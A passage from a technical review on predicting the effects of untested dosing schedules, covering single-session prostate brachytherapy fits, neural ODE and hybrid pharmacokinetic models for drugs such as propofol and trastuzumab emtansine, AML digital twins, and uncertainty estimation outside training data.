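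Kölmel and colleagues then restricted α/β to between 1 and 8 Gy, in line with the external-beam results. With this restriction, the LQL model scored better on the information criterion, by 8 points for low-risk cancer and 15 for intermediate-risk cancer. The group usually requires a lead of 10 points before calling a model superior. The ranking did not change when they left out any one schedule, but the fit could not separate α/β from δ, because a very low α/β with moderate straightening matched the data about as well as a higher α/β with stronger straightening.

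The table compares three versions of the model, using the low-risk estimates for the LQL version. The last column gives the single dose equivalent to two sessions of 13.5 Gy. BEDs are comparable only within a row, because each row uses its own α/β or curve.

| Model | BED of one session of 19 Gy | BED of two sessions of 13.5 Gy | Matching single dose (Gy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQ, α/β = 1.5 Gy | 260 | 270 | 19.4 |
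| LQ, α/β = 23 Gy | 35 | 43 | 21.9 |
| LQL, α/β = 1 Gy, δ = 0.31 per Gy | 121 | 160 | 24.3 |

The last two rows are both consistent with the trial's finding that two sessions are better, but their matching doses differ by more than 2 Gy. An analyst could therefore use either one to explain why 19 Gy failed and still not know which single dose to try next.

The straightening of the curve matters more in prostate cancer than in lung cancer because prostate cancer has a lower α/β, so its predicted effect depends more on the quadratic term, the disputed part of the formula. With an α/β of 10 Gy for lung cancer, the quadratic term provides 56% of the predicted effect of a 12.5 Gy session. With an α/β of 1.5 Gy for prostate cancer, it provides 93% of the predicted effect of a 19 Gy session.

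Even with the LQL model, the dose estimates for external-beam treatment and brachytherapy do not fully agree. In the external-beam analysis, controlling half of the cancers took the equivalent of 56 to 60 Gy in 2 Gy sessions. The corresponding brachytherapy estimates are 16 to 17 Gy with an unrestricted LQ model and 25 to 37 Gy with the LQL model. Part of the gap may arise because tissue close to the needles receives far more than the prescribed dose.

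### Other explanations for the poor results

A shortage of oxygen could also explain why one session did worse. In the randomised trial, follow-up scans found almost all recurrences at the site of the main original tumour. Cozzi and colleagues suggest that lack of reoxygenation made these areas harder to treat, and doubt that a larger single dose of brachytherapy would help much. The location alone is weak evidence because most of the cancer cells were there to begin with. Kölmel and colleagues added reoxygenation to the LQ model and the fit did not improve, but their version was simple and assumed that oxygen returned at the same rate whatever the dose.

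Another possible cause is how the radiation was distributed. Kölmel and colleagues cite calculations in which an uneven dose makes a schedule less effective, particularly when the dose per session is large, but they did not test this in their own data. A second session might also reach an area that the first had underdosed. Either effect could occur even if the cells responded as the LQ model predicts.

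A dose of 19 Gy may have been too low. A Spanish group reported PSA control of 66% at six years after 19 Gy and 82% after 20.5 Gy, in two series of 60 men. But poor results elsewhere with 20 and 21 Gy make it less likely that the low dose is the whole explanation.

Trials of single-session external-beam radiotherapy may help distinguish these explanations. PROSINT randomly assigned 30 men to one session of 24 Gy or five sessions of 9 Gy each. Among men with less favourable disease, 64% of the single-session group and 75% of the five-session group were free of PSA relapse at four years, but the trial was far too small to show whether the schedules differ. ONE-SHOT gives 19 Gy in one session, the same nominal dose as the failed brachytherapy schedule but without needles. Good long-term results would suggest a problem with how brachytherapy is delivered, while poor results would suggest a problem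 with the biology of a single dose.

After a median of 26 months, 7% of the 45 men in ONE-SHOT have had a PSA relapse. That is too early to judge, because recurrences in one brachytherapy trial of the same dose appeared a median of four years after treatment. Follow-up is much longer for some patients on divided schedules. Best, Spier and colleagues (2026), in *High-dose-rate monotherapy for localised prostate Cancer*, report on 351 men who received four sessions of 9.5 Gy, with a median follow-up of 13 years.

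## Predicting the effect of a dosing schedule absent from the data

Drug developers often have measurements from one dosing schedule and need to predict drug levels under another, such as small weekly doses instead of a large dose every three weeks. A mechanistic model uses equations that the modeller chose in advance, as the linear-quadratic model does in radiotherapy. A learned model must infer the relation between doses and levels from the data, and its accuracy on a new schedule depends heavily on how the doses enter the model.

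### Dose and time as plain inputs

The simplest learned model is a network that predicts drug concentration from a patient's characteristics, the dose and the time since the dose. In *Adoption of Machine Learning in Pharmacometrics*, Janssen, Bennis and Mathôt (2022) trained one on measured concentrations of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, using age, sex, dose and time as inputs. The network reproduced the drug's absorption and early decline reasonably well. But at times later than any in the training data, it predicted that the concentration would rise again, although the patient had taken no more warfarin. When they set the dose to zero, the network still predicted warfarin in the blood.

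After an injection, a one-compartment model gives the drug concentration as C(t) = (dose/V)e^(−kt), which is zero for a zero dose and otherwise always falls. A neural network trained only to pass close to the measured points doesn't have to have either property. It can fit those points by relying mostly on time and giving the dose too little weight, and a test on similar patients with similar doses would not reveal the problem.

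A modeller could remove the two visible errors by adding artificial data points with zero concentration at dose zero and at very late times. But as Janssen and colleagues point out, nobody can add the concentrations that the same patients would have had at other doses. Repeated dosing is also difficult to model because the network accepts only one dose. The modeller has to predict a separate curve for each dose and sum the curves, which is correct for a drug with linear kinetics but not for one with saturable kinetics, such as phenytoin.

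*Deep compartment models* (Janssen, Leebeek and colleagues, 2022) describes an early comparison between a network and a standard population model for the antibiotic gentamicin. The network predicted peak levels between 2.5 and 6.0 mg/L with less bias, but the standard model was more accurate outside that range, where the network had no training data.

### How a neural ODE handles doses and irregular times

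A neural ODE learns the rate of change of the concentration instead of the concentration itself. Bräm, Nahum and colleagues (2023), in *Low-dimensional neural ODEs and their application in pharmacokinetics*, start from this form:

dC/dt = f(C)

C(0) = dose / V

Here f is a neural network that replaces the −kC of the one-compartment model. A standard solver starts from C(0) and calculates the curve step by step. During training, the software compares the curve with each blood measurement at the time it was taken and adjusts the network to reduce the differences. Since the curve has a value at every moment, patients can have different numbers of measurements at irregular times.

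At each dosing time the solver pauses, adds dose/V to the current level and continues, so the network no longer has to process the dose. If the level has fallen to 2 mg/L when a dose that adds 8 mg/L is given, the solver restarts at 10 mg/L, and f gives the rate of removal at that level. A model trained on single doses can therefore simulate any sequence of doses.

Predicting the effect of a new dosing schedule relies on the structural assumption that the drug's removal depends only on its current level in the blood. The assumption fails when other tissues store the drug, as in the outer compartments of the propofol models. Modellers can allow for this by adding latent states, which are unmeasured quantities that can represent the tissues. Bräm and colleagues instead add a second network that depends on the time since the dose.

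They also show how such a model fails at a new dose. They simulated a drug with k = 0.1 and V = 2 and trained a neural ODE on a dose of 1, so the concentration never exceeded about 0.5. At a dose of 20, the true curve starts at 10, and the neural ODE predicted unrealistic concentrations, some of them negative. When they trained it on doses of 1 and 50, its predictions for doses of 5, 10, 20 and 35 closely matched the true curves.

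The second dose widens the range and also helps separate the effect of concentration from the effect of time. With only one dose, each concentration occurs at a single time after the injection, so the data cannot show whether removal slowed because the level had fallen or because time had passed. The two networks can then divide the effect between them in many ways that fit that dose equally well but give different predictions at any other dose.

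### From weekly to three-weekly dosing

In 2021, Lu and colleagues tested a neural ODE on trial data for trastuzumab emtansine, a breast cancer drug consisting of an antibody carrying a cell poison. They trained models on patients dosed either weekly or every three weeks, then predicted drug levels under the other schedule. They compared the neural ODE with a population pharmacokinetic model, an LSTM (a network that reads a sequence of measurements one at a time) and LightGBM (which combines many small decision trees).

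*From time-series deep learning to physics-constrained population pharmacokinetics* (Xu, Ruan and Jiang, 2026) reports that the neural ODE predicted best across schedules, though the paper's summary gives no figures for the margin. The model also correctly predicted no drug when the dose was zero. It was more elaborate than the equation above. One network set the starting state, the solver carried that state from dose to dose, and another network translated it into a concentration. The intermediate states have no clear physiological meaning, so a pharmacologist cannot compare them with a known clearance or volume.

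Few later studies have repeated this kind of test. Among the 17 studies in Xu and colleagues' evidence table, only Lu and colleagues trained a model on one real schedule and tested it on another. A related neural model predicts how trastuzumab emtansine affects blood platelets and can simulate untested schedules, but it was validated on held-out patients, which mainly tests prediction for new patients. A neural ODE for the antibiotic dalbavancin, published in 2025, could handle sparse data from 218 patients but also had only internal validation.

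In *High-dimensional neural ODE model to characterize clinical pharmacokinetics*, Huang, Bräm and colleagues (2026) pooled published data on 18 drugs that, like trastuzumab emtansine, join an antibody to a poison, in this case MMAE. They trained neural ODEs on single doses of 0.1, 0.5, 1.0, 1.8 and 2.4 mg/kg, then used them to predict the results of other single doses and of doses repeated weekly or every three weeks, from 0.3 to 3.0 mg/kg. One version had a separate network for each of four measured quantities, and another had a single network for all four.

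The error measure compares predicted and measured total exposure, each calculated as the area under the concentration curve. An error of 100% means the prediction is twice the measured value, and −100% means it is half.

| Quantity | Average error, separate networks | Average error, single network |
|---|---|---|
| All antibody | 9.4% | 5.2% |
| MMAE attached to antibody | −11% | −14% |
| Free MMAE | 6.6% | 17% |
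| Antibody still carrying MMAE | 40% | 31% |

These averages look good for a model trained without data on second doses, but positive and negative errors partly cancel in them. For antibody still carrying MMAE, both versions' predictions were too low at doses of 0.3, 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8 mg/kg every three weeks and too high at 1.88 mg/kg. The models received no information about which drug or study the data came from, so they must give nearly the same curve for 1.8 and 1.88 mg/kg. The opposite errors at these two doses therefore probably reflect differences between the studies.

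The new schedules also required less extrapolation than it seems. The single-dose data covered 21 days, the longest gap between doses, so each interval of a repeated schedule resembled something in the training data. Predictions beyond the observed times were less reliable than Huang and colleagues would expect from a traditional model. They recommend data covering at least five half-lives of the drug, after which about 3% remains.

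Repeated dosing can still produce new combinations of states. Shortly before a second dose, a patient may have almost no antibody carrying MMAE by one measure but more attached MMAE by another. No single-dose patient starts from that combination. The single-network version predicted that attached MMAE would disappear faster after later doses than after the first. Huang and colleagues think this may be realistic, but they could not find the cause in the network. Their procedure also reset the latent states to zero at every dose, which erased any record of drug stored in tissues.

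The model also performed poorly at low doses. In one of the two studies that tested 0.1 mg/kg, total antibody disappeared much faster than at higher doses, yet the fitted model was almost linear. When the model was retrained with different parts of the data left out, some versions had no data at 0.1 or 0.5 mg/kg, and the range of predictions became very wide. A neural ODE can represent nonlinear removal, but the training data must include the doses at which the nonlinearity appears.

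### Long-run regimes that the data never visited

*Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) proves a general limit on what a flexible model can learn from part of a system's behaviour when the system has more than one attractor. An attractor is a set of states that the system approaches and then stays in, such as a steady level or a repeating cycle. Its basin is the set of starting states that lead to it.

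A one-line equation is enough to illustrate the argument:

dx/dt = x − x³

Under the equation dx/dt = x − x³, x moves to 1 if it starts above zero and to −1 if it starts below zero, so the attractors are 1 and −1. Suppose that every measurement comes from the positive side. A second system could follow the same equation there but obey dx/dt = x − x³/9 on the negative side. The two halves join smoothly at zero, and the negative attractor is now at −3. Replacing the 9 with other positive numbers can put that attractor anywhere below zero. All these systems fit the data perfectly, and more measurements from the positive side cannot distinguish them.

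Göring and colleagues prove that the same holds in general for models flexible enough to represent any smooth system. Infinitely many of them have no error in the observed basins but an error above some fixed size in the unobserved ones. A training method may happen to pick a model that is accurate in both, but that model fits the data no better than the inaccurate ones do.

Knowing which terms the equation can contain can remove the ambiguity. SINDy, a method that builds equations from a list of candidate terms, has to estimate only a few coefficients. If the list is 1, x, x² and x³, a trajectory moving towards 1 determines all four coefficients, and the recovered equation correctly places the other attractor at −1. Göring and colleagues prove that one trajectory from one basin is enough if the list contains the right terms and the trajectory does not satisfy an algebraic equation built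 from them. A system resting at x = 1 fails the second condition, because we can infer from it only that the four coefficients add to zero.

The list of candidate terms matters as much as the data. A list without x³ can yield the equation dx/dt = −3x² + 4x − 1, which closely matches the true one near x = 1 but has no attractor at −1, and any solution that starts below 1/3 goes to minus infinity. But a very long list brings back the original ambiguity.

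The experiments used the Duffing oscillator, a standard test system that can settle at either of two resting points. Göring and colleagues trained each of three widely used black-box methods 50 times on four trajectories from one basin (the set of starting states that lead to one resting point). All three methods reproduced the training trajectories but failed in the other basin. Adding data from the same basin did not help, but using data from both basins quickly did. SINDy, which builds equations from a list of candidate terms, recovered both resting points when the list included the cubic term and failed without it.

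The networks could represent both basins. Göring and colleagues started with 20 recurrent networks, which calculate each state from the previous one. These networks already handled the whole system. After further training on data from only one basin, their error in the other basin rose about 20-fold, while their error in the first hardly changed. The further training had removed correct behaviour that was not needed to fit the remaining data.

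### What this means for drug levels

Most drug kinetics have a single attractor. After one dose the drug level falls to zero, and under a constant infusion with linear removal it approaches the same steady value whatever the starting level. The theorem does not apply to such systems, and Göring and colleagues report that current methods reproduce their long-run behaviour well.

Having a single attractor does not make predictions for a new dose reliable, however. The drug level that Bräm and colleagues simulated always returned to zero, yet their neural ODE failed at 20 times the training dose. The linear and saturable models of phenytoin both predict that a single dose eventually disappears, but they differ on how long the level stays high. The theorem only describes where a system ends up, and a patient can be harmed before then. In both cases, the difficulty is that the data do not determine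 the equation at states that no patient reached.

The theorem applies more directly to diseases that can end in different ways. For example, the immune system might clear a small infection but not a large one. Records of patients who all recovered would contain little information about infections that persist, and a different dose could change which outcome a patient reaches.

### Untested schedules for leukaemia patients

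A mechanistic model gives a definite prediction for a schedule that no patient has received, but that prediction is hard to check. Patients in remission from acute myeloid leukaemia often receive further cycles of the chemotherapy drug cytarabine, which suppresses the bone marrow. Their white blood cell counts fall, which puts them at risk of dangerous infections. Doctors can give G-CSF, a growth factor that stimulates the marrow to make white cells, but they disagree on whether and when to use it.

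In *AML consolidation therapy*, Reimann, Schalk and colleagues (2023) simulated these treatments with equations for the two drugs, the maturing blood cells and the leukaemia cells. They used 1,869 white cell counts from 65 patients to estimate six parameters for each patient, and took other parameters from earlier research. They call each patient's fitted model a digital twin.

A simulation study compared cytarabine on days 1, 2 and 3 with cytarabine on days 1, 3 and 5, under 334 combinations of G-CSF timing, cytarabine dose and cycle length. Treatment on consecutive days shortened white cell recovery in 99.6% of 32,565 simulated cycles, by a median of 3.5 days. Two clinical trials had already found recovery about three to four days faster at high doses. The simulations extended that finding to intermediate doses and other G-CSF schedules.

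To validate the model, Reimann and colleagues compared simulated recovery times with those in the two trials. Against the larger trial, the hazard ratio for recovery was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.25, p = 0.63). They took the lack of a significant difference as a sign that the other 332 combinations would also be realistic. But the interval is compatible with recovery rates about 30% lower or 25% higher than in real patients. The comparison also covered only two of the combinations. In addition, the trials used a long-acting form of G-CSF, while the simulations used daily doses of a shorter-acting one.

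The large number of simulated cycles adds little evidence, since they all come from the same equations and 65 patients. If the equations misrepresent the effect of timing, the error will recur in every simulated cycle. Reimann and colleagues recognised the risk of extrapolation and kept the drug doses at values that occurred in their data. They had no measured drug concentrations from which to estimate how the body handled other doses.

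In a second study, *Exploring innovative G-CSF schedules in AML cytarabine-based consolidation through a digital twin*, Reimann, Schalk and colleagues (2026) moved further from the data by simulating 323 schedules in the same 65 digital twins. G-CSF started between 23 days before and 21 days after the first cytarabine dose and continued for up to 14 days. They counted recovery time as zero if white cells never fell below 1,000 per microlitre.

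| Timing of G-CSF | Number of schedules | Mean recovery time (days) | Cycles with white cells below 1,000 per microlitre |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 19 | 88% |
| Overlapping with chemotherapy | 63 | 32 | 98% |
| After chemotherapy | 140 | 8 | 45% |
| Before chemotherapy | 119 | 6 | 28% |

One of the best schedules gave G-CSF for seven days, starting 13 days before chemotherapy, and prevented low counts in every simulated cycle. None of the 65 patients had received G-CSF on a before-chemotherapy or overlapping schedule. The model had reproduced individual patients' counts and group recovery times under treatments at least partly present in the data, but the patient records could not confirm the schedules it ranked best.

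A trial at an earlier stage of leukaemia treatment supports the warning about overlap. When patients received G-CSF together with chemotherapy, their neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, took longer to recover. A plausible reason, based on the model, is that G-CSF makes marrow cells divide and cytarabine is most toxic to dividing cells. The predicted benefit of giving G-CSF before chemotherapy has not been tested in a comparable trial.

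That benefit depends on how quickly the marrow settles after the last G-CSF dose. In the simulations, two days between that dose and chemotherapy were enough. The US label for the long-acting form advises against using it in the 14 days before chemotherapy, though the difference between the two forms may explain part of the discrepancy. If real marrow cells keep dividing longer than those in the model, a schedule that the model ranks among the best could act like the overlapping schedules, which it ranks worst.

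Reimann and colleagues also generated 100 artificial patients by randomly varying the parameters. This tests how sensitive the model is to its parameter values but leaves its structure unchanged, including the assumption that marrow cells respond to G-CSF in the same way before, during and after chemotherapy. They say it is unclear whether that assumption holds. They also suggest that individual errors might balance out across the group. However, an error in the shared equations would affect all the digital twins.

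The before-and-after comparison also depends partly on how the schedules are labelled. With 35-day cycles, starting G-CSF 13 days before one cycle is the same as starting it 22 days after the previous cycle began. The main difference is that the "before" schedule also protects the first cycle. Reimann and colleagues acknowledge that some of the earliest starting times would not be feasible, so the averages in the table do not compare options a doctor could choose between. They propose testing early G-CSF in a clinical trial or in mice.

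## Correcting a drug model with a neural network

A neural network can correct a mechanistic model by learning the difference between the model's predictions and the measurements. The combination is called a hybrid model, and it keeps the mechanistic equations. In 2026 Meir and colleagues built one for propofol and tested it on patients older and heavier than those in its training data.

### Known and learned parts

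Many hybrids simply add a network to the known rate of change, the form used in *Current state and open problems in universal differential equations for systems biology*. Meir and colleagues also separate the effect of the treatment from what the body would do without it:

dX/dt = F(X) + f(X) + [G(X) + g(X)] × u(t)

X is the state, such as the amount of drug in each compartment, and u is the treatment, such as an infusion rate. F and G come from the mechanistic model, while f and g are neural networks. All four can also depend on time and on the patient's characteristics. For the one-compartment model with an infusion of R mg per hour, this becomes:

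dC/dt = −kC + f(C) + [1/V + g(C)] × R

Suppose the published model gives a volume of 20 L but the patient's volume is 25 L. The known dose effect, 1/V, is then 0.05 when it should be 0.04, and g has to learn −0.01. Because g multiplies the dose, a correction learned at 80 mg per hour also applies at 160. This would not be guaranteed if the dose were a plain input to the network.

The equation assumes that, in a given state, the treatment's effect is proportional to the dose rate. This is a safe assumption for an injection into a vein, where doubling the dose doubles the amount of drug added to the blood. It would be wrong for radiotherapy unless the model tracked unrepaired damage as an extra state, because doubling a session's dose more than doubles its effect.

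### Why the known part stays fixed

A flexible neural network can fit what the mechanistic equations are meant to explain if the network and the mechanistic parameters are fitted together, which is the obvious way to train a hybrid. The model's predictions then depend little on the physics, as Takeishi and Kalousis warned in *Physics-Integrated Variational Autoencoders for Robust and Interpretable Generative Modeling* (2021).

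Suppose that true removal is 0.5C and all the data lie below 2 mg/L. A hybrid with k = 0.5 and a network that outputs zero fits the data perfectly, and so does one with k = 0.1 and a network that outputs −0.4C over that range. If the second network's output levels off at −0.8 above 2 mg/L, the model predicts removal of 1.6 mg/L per hour at 8 mg/L instead of 4. A planner aiming for 8 mg/L would then set the input to 1.6 mg/L per hour, which would hold the patient at only 3.2 mg/L.

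Meir and colleagues therefore fix the mechanistic part first, then train only the networks. If they had frozen k at a slightly wrong value of 0.4, the network would learn −0.1C and level off at −0.2. Removal at 8 mg/L would then be 3.4, much closer to the true value.

When the mechanistic parameters are unknown, another network, called an encoder, estimates them from the real data. It is first trained on many trajectories simulated from the mechanistic model, learning to recover the parameters that produced each one. Its estimates are meant to make the known equations useful and are not claimed to be the true parameters.

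Training the corrections also raises two practical problems. Doses are brief, so g is multiplied by zero for most of a record and learns little. Every simulated patient starts with drug-free blood, but training uses short windows cut from each record, and these seldom start that way. The team therefore made sure at least 15% of each training batch started at time zero and another 15% included a dose.

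### A pendulum pushed harder than before

The first experiment used simulated data from pendulums that were solid cylinders, while the known equations described a single weight on a massless rod. In the training data, a constant torque, or twisting force, of 10 to 12 newton metres acted on each cylinder. On new cylinders within that range, the hybrid and the black-box model did about equally well, and the mechanistic model had the highest error. At 12.5 to 13.5 newton metres, every model did worse, but the hybrid had the lowest error.

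In another test, the torque was 10 for ten seconds, and the models then predicted the next ten seconds under torques of 6 to 11. The hybrid again lost less accuracy as the torque moved away from the training range.

Meir and colleagues present the weight-on-a-rod model as incomplete physics, but its equation has the same form as the cylinder's:

dω/dt = −a sin θ + bτ

Here θ is the angle, ω the speed of rotation and τ the torque. With the right weight and rod length, a and b can take any positive values. A cylinder of average size in this experiment moves exactly like a 2.3 kg weight on a 3.4 m rod. The mechanistic model's errors therefore come from the parameters supplied by the encoder, not from its structure. The torque's effect is also exactly proportional to the torque, as the hybrid assumes. The experiment shows that a correct structural assumption helps outside the data, but it does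 not show that a network can repair a wrong one.

### Propofol doses for 12,155 patients

For the propofol experiment, Meir and colleagues took the age, sex, weight, height and opioid use of 12,155 people from MIMIC-IV, a database of US hospital records. They simulated the drug levels with the Eleveld model, which stood in for the real patient, and used the older Schnider model as the known part of the hybrid.

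Each simulated patient received 30 mg of propofol every ten seconds until the total dose was reached. The models had to choose the total that would bring the effect-site concentration closest to a target, which fell with age. The error was the percentage difference between the chosen dose and the best dose according to the Eleveld model. The networks trained only on patients aged 60 or under with a BMI of 30 or less.

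The black-box model gave the most accurate doses for new patients similar to those it was trained on. For patients over 60 or with a BMI above 30, the hybrid was the most accurate. The mechanistic model had the highest error in both groups. For patients who were over 60 and also had a BMI above 30, the hybrid was still the most accurate, but the black-box model was the least accurate. These rankings are based on averages over 20 repetitions of training and testing.

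*Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) reports a similar advantage for hybrid models of nerve cells, which predicted responses to unfamiliar stimuli.

### A simulated truth with the same compartments

The Schnider and Eleveld models both have three compartments and an effect site. They differ in their parameters and in how these depend on the patient. For any one simulated patient, the Schnider equations would have been exactly right with the right parameter values. Both models assume that the drug mixes instantly within each compartment, so the experiment could not reveal an error in that assumption.

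Meir and colleagues did not re-estimate the Schnider model's parameters from the training patients. The missing comparison matters because a mechanistic model with new parameters might have closed much of the gap without a network.

Fregolent, Schiavo and colleagues made that comparison with real measurements in *Blending Physics and Data to Model Hemodynamic Effects Under General Anesthesia*. They started with a mechanistic model of how propofol and the painkiller remifentanil affect blood pressure and heart rate, built from data on healthy people who were not having surgery. Using data from 40 operations, they adjusted three of its 21 parameters, which reduced the error in eight other operations by 23%. Their best hybrid, with 182 parameters, reduced it by 34%, so adjusting three parameters achieved about two thirds of the hybrid's improvement. All the operations took place at one hospital,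 so the study did not test the models outside their data.

The black-box model in the propofol experiment was also at a disadvantage because it tracked only the concentrations in the plasma and at the effect site, whereas the hybrid tracked those and the drug in the two outer compartments. A black-box model with the same four states would have made a fairer comparison. Although the networks had not been trained on patients over 60, the hybrid contained some information about older patients from the start, because Schnider's volunteers included people up to 81.

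Obesity is a harder test, but a BMI of 30 is well below the point at which the Schnider model's lean-mass formula turns downward. Freezing the model keeps that formula in place, so for a man 170 cm tall, the elimination constant still rises from about 0.45 per minute at a BMI of 30 to 1.97 at 200 kg. At that weight, the networks would have to correct an error far larger than any in their training data. An average over all patients with a BMI above 30 could easily hide a failure in the heaviest few.

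The list of possible doses also limited the errors. Patients aged 55 or over could receive only 1.0 to 1.5 mg/kg, in steps of 0.1, so no model's dose could differ from the best dose on the list by more than 50%. If the ideal dose for a very heavy patient was below 1.0 mg/kg, every model would still have been scored against a dose on the list.

The method also requires doses that are fixed in advance and unrelated to hidden differences between patients. In practice, anaesthetists watch the patient and give more to someone who stays awake, so the highest doses often go to the least sensitive patients. A network trained on records of such care could wrongly learn that large doses have weak effects. The simulation covered only the first three and a half minutes, so it did not test maintenance doses, for which errors in clearance matter more.

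Meir and colleagues expect hybrids to help only when the mechanistic knowledge is relevant but incomplete. If that knowledge is poor, a black-box model may do better, and if it is already good, a network may only add noise. *Hybrid2 Neural ODE Causal Modeling and an Application to Glycemic Response* (2024) notes that hybrids can also lose their causal validity as modellers add more flexible parts.

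### Keeping the network from repeating the equations

Modellers had tried to limit the network's influence before. Takeishi and Kalousis penalised differences between the full model's predictions and those of a physics-only version. *Robust Hybrid Learning With Expert Augmentation* (2022) used slightly modified versions of their penalties. *Latent State Space Extension for interpretable hybrid mechanistic models* (2023) penalised the learned part's changes to the mechanistic parameters. It proposed setting the penalty's strength by fitting the hybrid to noisy data simulated from the uncorrected model, where no correction is needed, and raising the penalty until the learned changes became negligible.

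A penalty on the size of the correction works when the form of the known equation is fixed. Richter and Kilbertus show in *OrthoReg* (2026) that it can fail when the method also chooses the equation's terms from a list, as SINDy does. To keep the equation short, such methods often penalise every coefficient, which makes the coefficients slightly too small, and the network then supplies the rest. In their two-term example, the true coefficients are both 1. With the penalty strengths they used for the standard method in their experiments, the equation gets coefficients of 0.90 and the network supplies the other 0.10 of each term.

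They also prove that training the network after the equation does not by itself prevent this overlap. Freezing the equations, as in the propofol model, stops the network from changing them, but the network can still learn effects that the equations could have expressed with better parameters.

Their remedy, orthogonal regularisation, penalises overlap instead of size. For each term φ on the list, the computer multiplies the network's output by φ at every data point, averages the products and squares the result. The sum over all terms, times a constant λ, is the penalty:

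penalty = λ × Σ (average of f × φ)²

If the list contains only the term C and the data are at 1 and 2 mg/L, a network that has learned −0.4C outputs −0.4 and −0.8. Multiplying these outputs by C gives −0.4 and −1.6, which average −1, so the penalty is λ. A network that outputs 0.2 and −0.1 gives products of 0.2 and −0.2. These average to zero, so it incurs no penalty, and no multiple of C fits its output better than zero does.

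Richter and Kilbertus tested this on a damped pendulum with three forces that no term on the list could represent exactly. When they changed the pendulum's parameters by 20%, the error in the predicted rates of change was about 2 with OrthoReg and about 790 with the size penalty. A second table in the paper gives 2.45 and 218 for the same comparison. Both tables show a large improvement, but these errors are relative to the signal, so an error of 2 is still larger than the quantity being predicted. Every method had a trajectory error of about 1 from unfamiliar starting positions. From familiar ones, OrthoReg's error was 12 times that of the size penalty.

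They also trained models on one basin of the Duffing oscillator and tested them on the other, while the necessary cubic term was missing from the list of terms. OrthoReg had the lowest error, 4.9 compared with 7.5 for the size penalty, but neither method came close to predicting the unseen basin.

Clinical data would be harder to work with. The experiments estimated rates of change from closely spaced measurements, such as 100 readings in six seconds, while a patient may have only a few blood tests. OrthoReg's advantage nearly disappeared when measurements were irregularly timed and disappeared completely when they were very noisy. Richter and Kilbertus did not test a drug model.

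Removing overlap does not make the listed terms correct either. In the phenytoin example, if the list contained only C, the network would have to learn the saturation from low-dose data, where it is barely visible.

### Platelet counts during chemotherapy

Chemotherapy damages the bone marrow, so the number of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot, falls in each cycle and then recovers. *Developing hybrid mechanistic and data-driven personalized prediction models for platelet dynamics* (Steinacker, Kheifetz and Scholz, 2025) compared model types on real platelet counts from 360 patients with lymphoma, fitting each model to a patient's early cycles and predicting the later ones.

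Their hybrids start from the Friberg model, in which dividing marrow cells P mature through three stages into circulating platelets C:

dP/dt = kP(1 − E)(C₀/C)^γ − kP

E is the effect of chemotherapy, C is the current platelet count, and C₀ is the patient's normal count. When the count is below normal, C₀/C is greater than 1 and the marrow cells divide faster. The strength of this response depends on γ. One hybrid model adds a neural network to the equation, and the other replaces the feedback term with a network.

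Both hybrids multiply the network's output by a factor that approaches zero as P does, so the network cannot push the number of cells below zero. Philipps, Körner and colleagues (2024) proposed this factor in *Non-Negative Universal Differential Equations With Applications in Systems Biology* because hybrids can otherwise predict negative amounts of a substance. Unlike Meir's team, Steinacker and colleagues readjusted the mechanistic parameters while training the network.

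The black-box model was a recurrent network that predicts each count from earlier counts and the treatment. The comparison also included the Henrich model, a more detailed mechanistic model in which damage can build up over several cycles. The table shows which model had the lowest average error.

| Patients | Trained on one cycle | Trained on two | Trained on three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day cycles, frequent counts (62) | Black-box | Black-box | Black-box |
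| 21-day cycles, frequent counts (73) | Henrich | Henrich | Black-box |
| 14-day cycles, sparse counts (96) | Henrich | Hybrid | Henrich |
| 21-day cycles, sparse counts (129) | Hybrid | Henrich | Black-box |

Some of these leads are small. With sparse counts and 21-day cycles, for example, the black-box model's lead over the Henrich model was not statistically significant. The hybrids beat the simple Friberg model and roughly matched the Henrich model without its extra biological assumptions.

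The black-box model's success is consistent with the propofol results, since most later cycles repeated a treatment the model had already seen in the same patient. Mechanistic knowledge also helped, because Steinacker and colleagues trained the model on simulated treatments from a Friberg model fitted to each patient before training it on that patient's real counts.

One patient's treatment did depart from the pattern. A delay before the fourth cycle gave the marrow extra time to recover, and the platelet count rose sharply. The mechanistic models and the hybrid with the added network predicted the rise. The black-box model largely missed it, although it predicted the patient's low points best. A single patient is weak evidence, but treatment planners would want to simulate changes such as a delayed cycle.

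### Uncertainty outside the data

A planner could use a hybrid more safely if the model's uncertainty grew with distance from the data. Modellers usually estimate this uncertainty with an ensemble. They train the same hybrid several times from different random starting values and treat the spread of the predictions as the uncertainty.

However, the members may make similar predictions because they share a design. In the earlier example of a network that takes over removal, the rates predicted by ten networks might all level off above 2 mg/L. At 8 mg/L, they would all predict removal of about 1.6 mg/L per hour, when the true rate is 4. Giampiccolo, Iacca and Marchetti (2026) found in *A novel approach to quantify out-of-distribution uncertainty* that standard ensembles can be overconfident in this way because their members tend to behave alike in unfamiliar conditions.

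COSBI's *Taming Uncertainty in AI Models* (2025) describes an alternative to standard ensembles that deliberately makes the members' equations differ in chosen regions of the state space while controlling how well each one fits the training data. The method uses mode connectivity, the finding that paths of almost equally good parameter settings often connect separately trained networks. Its uncertainty estimates were more reliable than those of standard ensembles on three benchmark systems and a model of cell death. The modeller still has to decide where the members should disagree, which is hard if nobody suspects that a region is unfamiliar.

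Researchers still use ordinary ensembles. *Universal differential equations for quantifying NF-κB—p53 signaling crosstalk* trained ten hybrid models for each experiment and excluded those whose predictions diverged, leaving at least eight. Excluding them is reasonable if they failed to train, but it can also remove disagreement that the ensemble's spread should include.

Other methods assign probabilities to the network's parameters. *Assessment of uncertainty quantification in universal differential equations* (2025) compares ensembles with two such methods on synthetic examples. *Hybridndiff-UQ* uses a probabilistic network for the unknown part and carries its uncertainty through the known equations. The resulting uncertainty estimate does not include errors in those equations.

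Two members of the propofol team are now involved in a hybrid model of the heart and circulation for critically ill children. Eytan, Mannor and Shalit describe it in *Fusing mechanistic and data-driven models for decision making in dynamic environments*. The model is meant to withhold its prediction when its confidence is low. They plan to run it in two children's intensive care units without showing doctors its output, so researchers can check whether it withholds the predictions that would have been wrong.

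## Glucose models that get the direction of a treatment effect wrong

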